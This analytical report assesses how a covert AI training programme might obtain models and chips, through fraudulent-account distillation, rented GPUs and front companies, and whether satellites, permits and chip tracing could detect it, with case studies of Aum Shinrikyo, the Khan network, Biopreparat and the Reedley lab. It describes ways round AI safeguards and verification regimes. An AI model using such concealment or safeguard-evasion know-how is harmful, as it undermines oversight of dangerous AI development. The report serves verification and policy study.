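A false identity may not be enough to gain access to the strongest models. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting a model to vetted customers is probably a better defence than looking for fraud among millions of accounts, though it also shuts out legitimate users.

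An actor can combine hosted and downloaded models. The consultant in Mali used Claude to design and build the surveillance system, but the finished system runs on local models. When Anthropic closed the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with engineering, but the system was unaffected. A covert team could similarly use a hosted model for innocent-looking programming and a downloaded one for the revealing work, though the downloaded model would be somewhat less capable.

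Fraud by others also helps narrow the gap, because a rogue actor can download a model that results from a campaign of fraudulent accounts without running the campaign itself. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then used another American company's leading model, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly grading the answers, because its staff thought both had weaker safeguards. Anthropic warns that a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards.

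If the actor has no chips, it can run the downloaded model on rented ones. The cloud provider sees a customer using a few servers but normally does not read the conversations with the model. For a small programme, this is probably the most private way to rent.

### How large a programme could rent

If an H100 rents for $2 to $3 an hour, eight cost about $12,000 to $17,000 a month, a normal bill for a start-up or a university group. A small programme's amount and pattern of use would look like those of thousands of legitimate customers, so it could probably continue for years. It would mainly risk exposure if someone traced a payment or if it sent dangerous requests to a hosted model.

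Renting a thousand H100s would cost $1.4 million to $2.2 million a month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 290 days on these chips and cost $14 million to $21million, well below the $35 million it would cost to buy them. A provider would want a contract and evidence that a customer this large could pay, so a stolen card and an invented name would not be enough. A front company with a believable AI business could offer both. Heavy use for a year or more is normal for such a company, so the middle aim could also stay secret on rented chips as long as nobody looked closely at the owner.

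Renting under a false identity is much harder for the large aim. ByteDance's reported arrangement in Malaysia involved about 36,000 Nvidia B200s, or roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the provider, Aolani Cloud, needed a build-out worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware it had before the deal. A customer that size has to negotiate for capacity that may not exist yet, and it attracts attention from lenders, chip suppliers and journalists. An unknown company would probably face questions before its first training run, whereas a well-known one could rent the chips openly and conceal only what it was training.

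An actor could divide the work among several providers so that each saw only a medium-sized customer, but each extra contract would give another company a chance to check who was paying. Training split across providers is slower, so this approach makes more sense for separate experiments than for one huge run.

Renting also leaves evidence that the actor can't destroy. A team that owns its servers can wipe or scrap them, but a cloud provider may keep invoices and usage records long after the customer has gone. These records would matter most under an agreement that limited the size of training runs, because inspectors could use them to see how many chips the customer had used and for how long.

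## Whether a hidden facility could be found

Whether outsiders would recognise a building full of AI chips depends mostly on how much electricity it uses. Tens of thousands of chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite images, whereas a site with a hundred chips looks like any other small building with air conditioning.

### What a data centre looks like from outside

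Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which cooling equipment has to remove from the building. Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of AI data centres, searches satellite images for this equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the walls. It also looks for backup generators, usually a row of diesel units beside the building, and for a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features, but the combination is distinctive.

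The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Epoch AI counts and measures the cooling units and their fans, then uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove. From this it works out the power available to the computers, and divides that by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied about 210 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. About 80 per cent of the power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. But misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

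New construction is visible too. The Sentinel-2 satellite passes often enough for its free images to show roughly when builders clear the land and put on a roof, though the images are too coarse to show a cooling fan. Drones with thermal cameras can help show when the site starts running. This evidence is mainly useful for large projects, because a small one seldom needs a new building.

Even large data centres that nobody is hiding can lack the usual signs. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

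A utility could also search its electricity records for data centres, whose load is high and nearly constant, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But a constant load isn't enough to identify a data centre, because cold stores, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That is an average of 75 megawatts each, more than twice what 20,000 H100s would need.

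Other methods are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding an unknown one. Chips training a model exchange huge amounts of data, but this traffic stays inside the building, and the site's internet connection may carry little that looks unusual. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions, even from underground machinery. But someone has to place them near the site first, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to check a location that investigators already suspect.

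### What the paperwork reveals

Satellite images are far more useful to someone who knows roughly where to look, and that information usually comes from documents. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports, company announcements and social media. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found data centres by accident, including Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for one of Meta's in a business park.

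Permits are often the most detailed source. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity is a reasonable guide to the site's size, though less so for the largest AI data centres. The application may also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. However, local governments vary in what they publish, and the named owner may be a shell company.

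Documents often don't show who uses the chips. Even when Epoch AI has thoroughly analysed a site, it sometimes can't tell which AI company is renting the computing power, because the companies keep their contracts secret. An actor who hid only a data centre's owner or purpose could have it listed in the public database without anyone realising what it was.

By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI had located data centres with about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten give an earlier figure of 15 per cent, but that is a share of chips. Measuring capacity gives more weight to sites with powerful new chips, and the database has also grown. The remaining capacity may not be hard to find, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, and warns that it may miss many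 sites below 100 megawatts.

It is easier to find out who bought a chip than where it went. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the institute's researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, slightly more than three quarters, to the companies that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could identify many of these owners, but that hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, currently have no known owner.

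Trade and company records can identify a chip importer and its owners, but investigators may still have to find the facility. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. It also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

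*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, partly because several modest sites may eventually be able to work together as one large one. Inspectors could start with existing technology, by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments successfully tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

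### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how small a site could be before the physical signs stopped being useful for finding it. They assumed about 1 kilowatt per chip and an owner who makes no effort to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Other users with similar equipment or load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
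| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers of a kind that is economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. An array of tall towers beside a fairly small building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer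 look.

With 1,000 H100s, the owner can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or a medium-sized office block. With 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container cooled by units like those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but this doesn't help much if the building looks ordinary from the outside.

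The main test of satellite detection is Joshua Clymer's image-classifying program, published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are very little evidence for a precise limit. The largest missed site was 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no evidence about sites between that size and 10 megawatts, and detection might begin to fail anywhere in that range. This is also the only open study behind the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones.

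The limit could also be too optimistic. Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms per million buildings, and someone would have to check them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false alarm rate. They suggest combining satellite images with power records, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a surprising amount of electricity. Few buildings would stand out in both, so there would be fewer to check.

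The number of similar sites matters because each one takes time to rule out. If a team of inspectors visited one data centre a day, it could visit every one above 10 megawatts in one to four years. Visiting every one above 0.1 megawatts would take the same team 27 to 82 years. More teams would shorten this, but a hidden site might not be on any list of data centres.

All these methods detect power or heat, not computing. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s if each needs 1 kilowatt, but only about 6,000 if each needs 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, as Parshall estimated. Pilz and colleagues found that leading clusters have become about a third more efficient each year. If that continues, a 10-megawatt site in three years will have more than twice the computing capacity of one today. A government whose detection had not improved would then miss much more capable facilities.

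Even today, a site just below the breaking point, with 10,000 H100s, could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days at the speed assumed earlier. The small and middle aims need at most about a tenth as many chips, so satellites would seriously threaten only the large aim.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about deliberate concealment. They think nobody could completely rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They say they have not investigated concealment in depth and that its effects are very uncertain.

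Koopmanschap and Barten put a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster at about a million chips, the number they expect to remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A million H100s would have about two thirds of the capacity of the largest known data centre. The real maximum is probably far lower, since the missing chips must include many that ordinary companies bought and never publicly disclosed.

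Cryptocurrency mining is a useful test because miners also run large numbers of computers day and night and have sometimes had to hide them from the authorities. China banned mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimated Bitcoin miners' locations from their internet addresses, found that China's share of the world total fell to zero that July and August. In September it was back above 20 per cent, and the centre concluded that a large underground industry had formed. Bitcoin mining used more than 10 gigawatts worldwide at the time, so a fifth would have needed at least two gigawatts, enough to power 200 sites with 10,000 H100s each.

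That is a lot of electricity to hide in a country with extensive surveillance. The Chinese mines suggest that many small sites can survive a ban, but they are weak evidence that one big site could. Mining is easy to divide among small sites because the machines hardly need to communicate, whereas chips training one large model exchange data constantly. Some local officials may also have known about mines and left them alone. Internet addresses are unreliable evidence of location, and the drop to zero may partly reflect miners disguising where they were until the first crackdown had passed.

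Cambridge researchers could measure hidden cryptocurrency mining only because miners connect to shared online pools to earn money. They knew roughly how much mining was going on, but not where the machines were. An AI programme that trained a model for its own use would not have to report to anyone in this way.

Electricity theft has sometimes exposed small cryptocurrency mines. In May 2021, West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, England, that they suspected was a cannabis farm because a police drone had detected a lot of heat and people had been visiting at all hours. Inside, they found about 100 Bitcoin mining machines running on stolen electricity. The machines probably used at least as much power as 100 H100s. The site was far too small for satellite searches to find, and the police found it only because it looked like a cannabis farm.

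An AI programme would have little reason to steal electricity. Power is a cryptocurrency miner's main running cost, but for an AI cluster it is small compared with the price of the chips. A hundred H100s cost about $3.5 million, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour their electricity would cost about $140,000 a year. Cases of theft are therefore better evidence of how careless miners get caught than of how many well-funded sites exist.

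### How far a Chinese project might get

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated how much a hidden project could achieve. Its scenario *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. The group estimated that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving clear proof. The group assumed that the Chinese effort began a year before the deal and that the United States carried out its own part competently.

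In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these small shares would amount to roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even 200,000 is twice the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider when they discuss concealment. China would have to hide one enormous site or many smaller ones.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write parts of the scenario, the group expects large data centres and customer records to account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Researchers using mainly public information have traced only about 78 per cent to an owner, so the plan relies on governments using private records to trace many more. They probably would, but nobody has tested how many more.

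After the count, the two governments would move the chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit. This would make a hidden site easier to prosecute, because unlicensed chips would be evidence of a violation regardless of what they had been computing.

The group accepts that China might keep the last 1.5 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project of that size would need "somewhere north of a decade" to build an AI that gave China a decisive advantage over everyone else. The deal is supposed to have achieved its purpose by then, so the plan can work even if some cheating goes undetected.

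In the scenario, if the race continued, the leading companies would reach superintelligence in 2031, a year or so after the pause begins. If China cheats, its hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044, even though the algorithms are public and the project starts with models close to the frontier. A reader doubted this and asked why one year of work should take more than ten. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the hidden project would have only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. There would be 200 million in the open, roughly half of them used for AI research.

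*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would take about six times as long, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a hidden project with a hundredth of the computing power would take about 36 times as long, or 12 to 64 times using the ends of the range. At the central estimate, it would need decades to match a year of open research.

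The scenario's figure of 13 or 14 years is shorter than this, presumably in part because the hidden project can use discoveries made in the open. The calculation is very rough. Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

### Objections to the estimate

A hidden project could most easily shorten the decade by using other people's algorithms. *AI 2040* would make all AI research public so that governments and outside scientists could see what the companies were doing, but a hidden project could read the research too. This is largely why the AI Futures Project wants open progress to come from more chips instead of better algorithms.

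Another reader of the scenario pointed out a side effect of this policy. If governments hold back algorithms while the supply of chips keeps growing, there may be easy improvements that nobody has made, and a hidden team that found one would gain more than if everyone had been looking. The policy also depends on regulators in many countries recognising algorithmic advances.

A hidden project might also steal a finished model or copy one by training on its answers (distillation). Larsen lists both as open problems. The scenario assumes that developers will eventually agree on whether they can prevent the theft of a model's parameters. The group is also looking for better ways to limit how much a project could learn by distillation. The campaigns against Claude show how hard it is to stop copying when a company sells access to the public. If the hidden project could keep copying the best open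 models, it would stay close behind them instead of starting from the models of 2030.

Some readers think that a new kind of AI could make the number of chips irrelevant. One argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing advanced research. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, which is close to the 88 per cent that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. These figures are a reason to doubt that a small team would succeed with anything like present methods, but they could be a poor guide to methods that nobody has invented yet.

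Keeping such a discovery secret might not save the agreement either. In the same discussion, a commenter noted that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of the new algorithm, and each could then run it on hidden chips. The commenter expected that governments could build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than outsiders could, so a private group would probably not be the first to exploit the discovery.

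Astral Codex Ten accepts that the plan will work only for a limited time. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers and no agreement could rely on verification alone. Astral Codex Ten hopes this is more than a decade away, but the estimates of how quickly computing needs are falling don't rule out a much earlier date for some dangerous abilities.

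Officials would be more likely to have a set of suspicious facts, such as missing chips, an odd building and an informant with a grudge, than unambiguous evidence. The 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed show how inconclusive such facts can be. An American president with similar evidence about China might ignore it to save the deal, or abandon the deal over an accounting error. A mistake like the one about the Wisconsin data centre could make an ordinary site look like a huge secret project.

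China would have to consider these reactions before deciding to cheat. It could safely hide less than the estimate suggests if the United States were willing to demand an inspection on moderate suspicion, and more if American officials insisted on proof. The estimate therefore depends on politics as well as on satellites and sales records, and forecasts of how people will act on doubtful evidence are not very reliable.

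The AI Futures Project also relies on detection improving after the deal begins. It says that by 2040 the two governments, using dependable lie detectors and AI auditing that protects private data, could be very confident that no covert project existed. It thinks investigators would very probably find a project of this size even without these inventions, but is less sure. The predicted improvement is mostly speculative until such lie detectors exist.

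### How a private actor's position differs

The estimate of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent should not be applied to a billionaire or a sect. China makes some of its own AI chips, controls its own customs service and could order officials not to cooperate with foreign investigators. A private actor would have to buy its chips. If governments later searched sales records, as *AI 2040* proposes, they would ask the buyer to show them the chips, and investigators would first visit the front company used for the purchase.

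Local police also have better access than a foreign government would. They can usually obtain electricity records, which a hostile state could withhold from foreign investigators, and they can search a building they suspect. They could therefore quickly find a private facility even if the same concealment might protect a state's facility for years.

But someone has to suspect the building first. A programme with 1,000 H100s would have 0.0005 per cent of the computing power in the scenario, and its cooling and electricity use would resemble those of a hospital or a large hotel. No satellite search proposed so far would identify it. The authorities would more likely hear about it from an employee, a supplier or a bank, or discover it while investigating something else.

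The argument about slow progress applies even more strongly to a private actor trying to overtake the leading companies. With 1,000 chips against a hundred million, the actor would have no realistic chance of succeeding with today's methods. The argument does not apply to someone who only wants a downloaded model's help with a weapon.

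## What past clandestine weapons programmes achieved and how they were found

There is no known case of a private actor running a large AI programme in secret, so the best guide is the record of secret weapons work. A Japanese sect made nerve gas and tried to make biological weapons. A Pakistani metallurgist sold nuclear equipment through companies in several countries. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme inside a civilian organisation. In California, a fugitive businessman kept thousands of vials, some labelled as dangerous germs, in a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. His laboratory is a good recent test of how long shell companies and a false name can protect someone in a rich country, though it was probably not a weapons programme.

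| | Aum Shinrikyo | A.Q. Khan's network | Biopreparat | Reedley laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A sect led by Shoko Asahara | The head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, with private dealers | The Soviet state | Jia Bei Zhu, a businessman wanted in Canada |
| Money | Assets of several hundred million dollars or more | About $100 million from Libya alone | Up to about $1 billion a year for the whole Soviet programme | Nearly $4 million from test sales, and $1.3 million in unexplained transfers |
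| Staff | Science graduates who were believers | Dozens of engineers, dealers and suppliers | 30,000 or more | Inexperienced local workers and a few associates |
| Cover | Religious status and trading companies | Trading companies and ordinary workshops | Civilian medicines and vaccines | Companies in other people's names, and a false identity |
| Time before exposure | About 5 years | About 16 years | About 16 years | About 2 years |
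| Result | Two deadly sarin attacks; failed biological attacks | Centrifuge technology for Iran, North Korea and Libya | A large arsenal | Fake COVID tests |
| Exposed by | Soil samples, then an attack | Informants and a seized cargo | A defector | A cheated customer, then a building inspector |

### A sect with its own scientists

Shoko Asahara started Aum Shinrikyo in the 1980s as a yoga school and turned it into a sect that expected the end of the world. By 1995 it had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan, more than a thousand of whom had handed over their possessions and moved into its communes. Its computer shops and restaurants brought in money, and its trading companies bought chemicals and laboratory equipment. Japan legally recognised it as a religion, which made the police reluctant to investigate it.

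*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the most detailed account of the sect's weapons work. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, the researchers interviewed important members of the sect, some of them on death row. The sect's scientists were young graduates who had joined out of belief. Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses, led the biological work, and Masami Tsuchiya, a chemist, led the work on sarin, a nerve agent.

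The biological work failed. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, the sect set up its first laboratories in spring 1990 and attempted a botulism attack in Tokyo around the same time, to punish voters for rejecting it. In October 1992 members went to Congo to look for the Ebola virus. In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain. None of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. Bleek points out in *CNS Issue Brief* that the sect carried on despite these failures.

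The chemical work went much better. The sect had sarin by 1993 and used it in June 1994 in the city of Matsumoto, where it killed seven people within days. In March 1995 members released more of it on the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that this attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500. But a factory built to produce sarin by the ton never worked properly.

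Outsiders had several warnings. In 1993 neighbours of the Tokyo building complained about a foul smell, and the sect refused to let local officials inside. That September, Australian customs officers caught members carrying mislabelled chemicals through Perth airport, and a court fined two of them. After the Matsumoto attack, the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Villagers near the sect's main compound then complained about fumes, and by the end of 1994 the police had found traces of sarin in the soil there, which a newspaper reported on New Year's Day. The police planned a raid for 22 March 1995, but the sect learned of the plan and attacked the underground on 20 March to disrupt the investigation.

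The sect therefore stayed free for five years mainly because nobody put the pieces together. It was not particularly good at hiding.

### A supply chain for nuclear equipment

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and built an enrichment laboratory there. Many Western governments restricted sales of complete equipment, so Khan's buyers ordered parts from a large number of small suppliers. From about 1987 Khan and some of those suppliers sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

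The Libyan order shows how the network operated. Bukhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, managed much of it from Dubai, where trading companies appeared as the buyers. Engineers and dealers from Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Turkey and South Africa made parts or found others to make them. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of components and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. A workshop that saw only a few metal parts had little chance of guessing their purpose.

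People higher up in the network knew much more, and some of them informed American and British intelligence. One was reportedly Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who supervised the work in Malaysia. In October 2003, acting on the informants' information, the authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and handed over its records. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him almost at once.

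The network traded for 16 years before the public learned of it, but Western agencies knew about it sooner. They had been interested in Khan since the 1970s, and George Tenet, who headed the CIA when the network was exposed, later said that the agency had been inside Khan's house and facilities. The agencies let the trade continue partly to learn more about it. The organiser of a covert programme can't tell whether agencies have failed to find it or are watching it and waiting to act.

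The customers did not quickly get enriched uranium from what they bought. Inspectors found much of Libya's equipment still in packing crates, and Libya had not enriched any useful amount of uranium. Iran bought drawings and sample parts in about 1987 but did not announce its first successful enrichment until 2006.

### A state programme behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat about a year later. Biopreparat's main purpose was to develop biological weapons for the military. Officially it was a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines, and it did produce some. It had dozens of sites and at least 30,000 staff. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole Soviet programme cost close to $1 billion in 1990.

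An accident nearly exposed the wider programme ten years before any insider did. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The American government suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders could not visit the city to check, and the question stayed open until the Soviet Union collapsed.

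Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American officials then pressured the Soviet leadership and visited several sites in 1991. Alibek left for the United States in 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that year that the programme had existed. His admission came three years after Pasechnik's defection, and a private company could not have resisted the police for nearly that long.

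### An unlicensed laboratory in a small town

Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen, had long hidden behind companies before he came to California. In 2016 a Canadian court ordered him and his associates to pay 330 million Canadian dollars for stealing an American company's cattle-breeding technology. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in 2023, describes dozens of companies he had set up in Canada, China, the United States, Uruguay, the British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands. The Canadian court found that employees were shareholders only "on paper" and that Zhu treated the companies as interchangeable.

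He did much the same in the United States, now under the name David He. He ran Universal Meditech and later Prestige Biotech, while claiming to be only their representative. Two of his older companies lent Universal Meditech $240,000 in 17 instalments, although the group they belonged to was supposed to be defunct. The committee also found more than $1.3 million in transfers from Chinese banks that it could not explain, since a business that bought its goods in China should have been sending money there. The cover was cheap to set up, with an accountant charging $625 to create a Nevada holding company, according to one internal receipt.

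The business sold COVID tests. According to *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, Zhu imported faulty tests from China and sold more than a million of them as American-made. He hired people who would not ask questions, including supermarket workers, mobile-phone salespeople and stay-at-home parents. Some came through a public job scheme that subsidised their employer. They later told the jury that they had known the work was wrong but were afraid of Zhu and of losing their jobs.

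A customer exposed the fraud by suing in mid-2022. A court-ordered inspection of the Fresno premises found imported tests, laboratory animals, and germs and toxins stored in drinks containers. Zhu moved the business to a warehouse in Reedley, a nearby town of 26,000 people, and changed the company's name. The committee attributes the move to a fire and the threat of eviction, while prosecutors say he was trying to escape the lawsuit.

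In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforced Reedley's building code, noticed a garden hose coming out of a hole in the warehouse wall. She went inside and found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of diseases such as HIV. She told the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials returned with a warrant in March 2023, and federal agents arrested Zhu that October.

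Zhu's false name did not hide his identity well from people who had worked for him. A former employee told Harper that the boss was called Jesse, the name Zhu had used earlier. The investigators also found his old companies' documents and tax records in the warehouse.

The purpose of the germs is still disputed. The committee found no sign that the company was making tests at Reedley and could see no commercial reason for most of the samples. Prosecutors said in May 2026 that three federal agencies had traced the germs and animals to a failed attempt to make COVID tests in Fresno and found no risk to people. That explanation is reasonable, and the committee thought that the labels, apart from one reading "Ebola" on a freezer, did not fit a weapons programme. But many of the vials had no label or one in code, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not test them before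 local officials destroyed them. Newsweek reported that the agency "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

A jury convicted Zhu of all 12 charges in May 2026. In ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), Reedley's city manager said that none of the charges concerned the germs. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports that Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial in October and that the court postponed sentencing until 14 December.

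The case extended to Las Vegas, where police and FBI agents searched a house belonging to one of Zhu's companies on 31 January 2026. They found refrigerators, a centrifuge and more than a thousand samples in a locked garage. Zhu's lawyer denies that Zhu was involved in any laboratory there. According to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides by the SNCTC, a Nevada police intelligence centre, someone had moved the material from California for a laboratory that never opened, and it had been in the house since late 2023. It had therefore been there for about two years while Zhu was in custody. Short-term tenants rented rooms in the house. The raid came after several people had fallen severely ill, according to the office of Jim Costa, Reedley's congressman, in *Costa, Valadao Call for Passage of Public Health Lab Safety Legislation* (2026).

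The city manager told the Fresno Bee that anyone could have found the link to Reedley with an online records search (*A biolab was found in Vegas*, 2026). The contents turned out to be less alarming than the raid suggested. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of the items were consistent with parts for diagnostic tests, and that the old influenza samples among them had not been engineered. However, the laboratory had tested only 15 of the 1,266 samples by the time of the slides. NBC News Las Vegas' *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors also dropped a federal gun charge against the property manager.

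### Whether skill and management matter more than materials

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in biological weapons, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge matters more than equipment, especially in biology, because living organisms behave unpredictably. Teams hold much of this knowledge collectively, so secrecy harms a programme when managers keep team members apart or choose sites and staff for their ability to keep the work hidden.

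Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, describes Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat plant in Kazakhstan that took over an anthrax weapon developed elsewhere. Its managers had written instructions and brought in experienced staff, but they still needed years to get the process working.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, makes a related argument about nuclear weapons in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), with an emphasis on management. Hymans argues that programmes do well when political leaders let scientists work to professional standards, and badly when leaders bully them, demand quick results and set rival teams against each other. An essay by Hymans in *Foreign Affairs* the same year compared nuclear programmes started before and after 1970. All seven of the earlier programmes succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later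 ones succeeded, and those three took about 17 years, even though the technology was by then much better known. Hymans blames the way authoritarian governments in many of the later countries ran their programmes, although tighter export controls and foreign pressure presumably slowed them too.

Aum fits the theory in biology but only partly in chemistry. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe". The sect had one trained person in each field, with the same money and the same secrecy, but got very different results. The amount of tacit knowledge a task needs therefore matters as much as the organisation's secrecy. Management also played a part, because Asahara could order and fund any project, but his subordinates had little reason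 to tell him that it had failed.

Khan's customers are good evidence for the theory, since Libya had the money and the equipment but made almost no progress. Pakistan is harder to explain, because it built its own centrifuges in secret and under export restrictions. But it had a state's resources, thousands of staff and a director who had seen the machines working in Europe. Khan also had unusual freedom to run his laboratory, which is what Hymans would recommend.

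Biopreparat is the main counterexample to the claim that secrecy ruins research, because it was extremely secretive and still produced a large arsenal. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that it achieved much less than one would expect from so much money and so many people. This seems right, but it means that secrecy makes research less efficient without necessarily preventing success. The Soviet Union could make up for this with 30,000 employees, but a private actor couldn't employ that many people or hide them.

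Reedley is a weak test because fraud was profitable even without any scientific work. But if the federal agencies are right, Universal Meditech tried to make a fairly simple medical product and failed. People chosen because they won't ask questions are unlikely to be good at research.

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, also support the argument about skill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist with decades of experience, sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and some scientists still doubt the conclusion. If it is correct, one expert with access to a government laboratory made a deadly biological weapon, which a rich sect had failed to do in several years.

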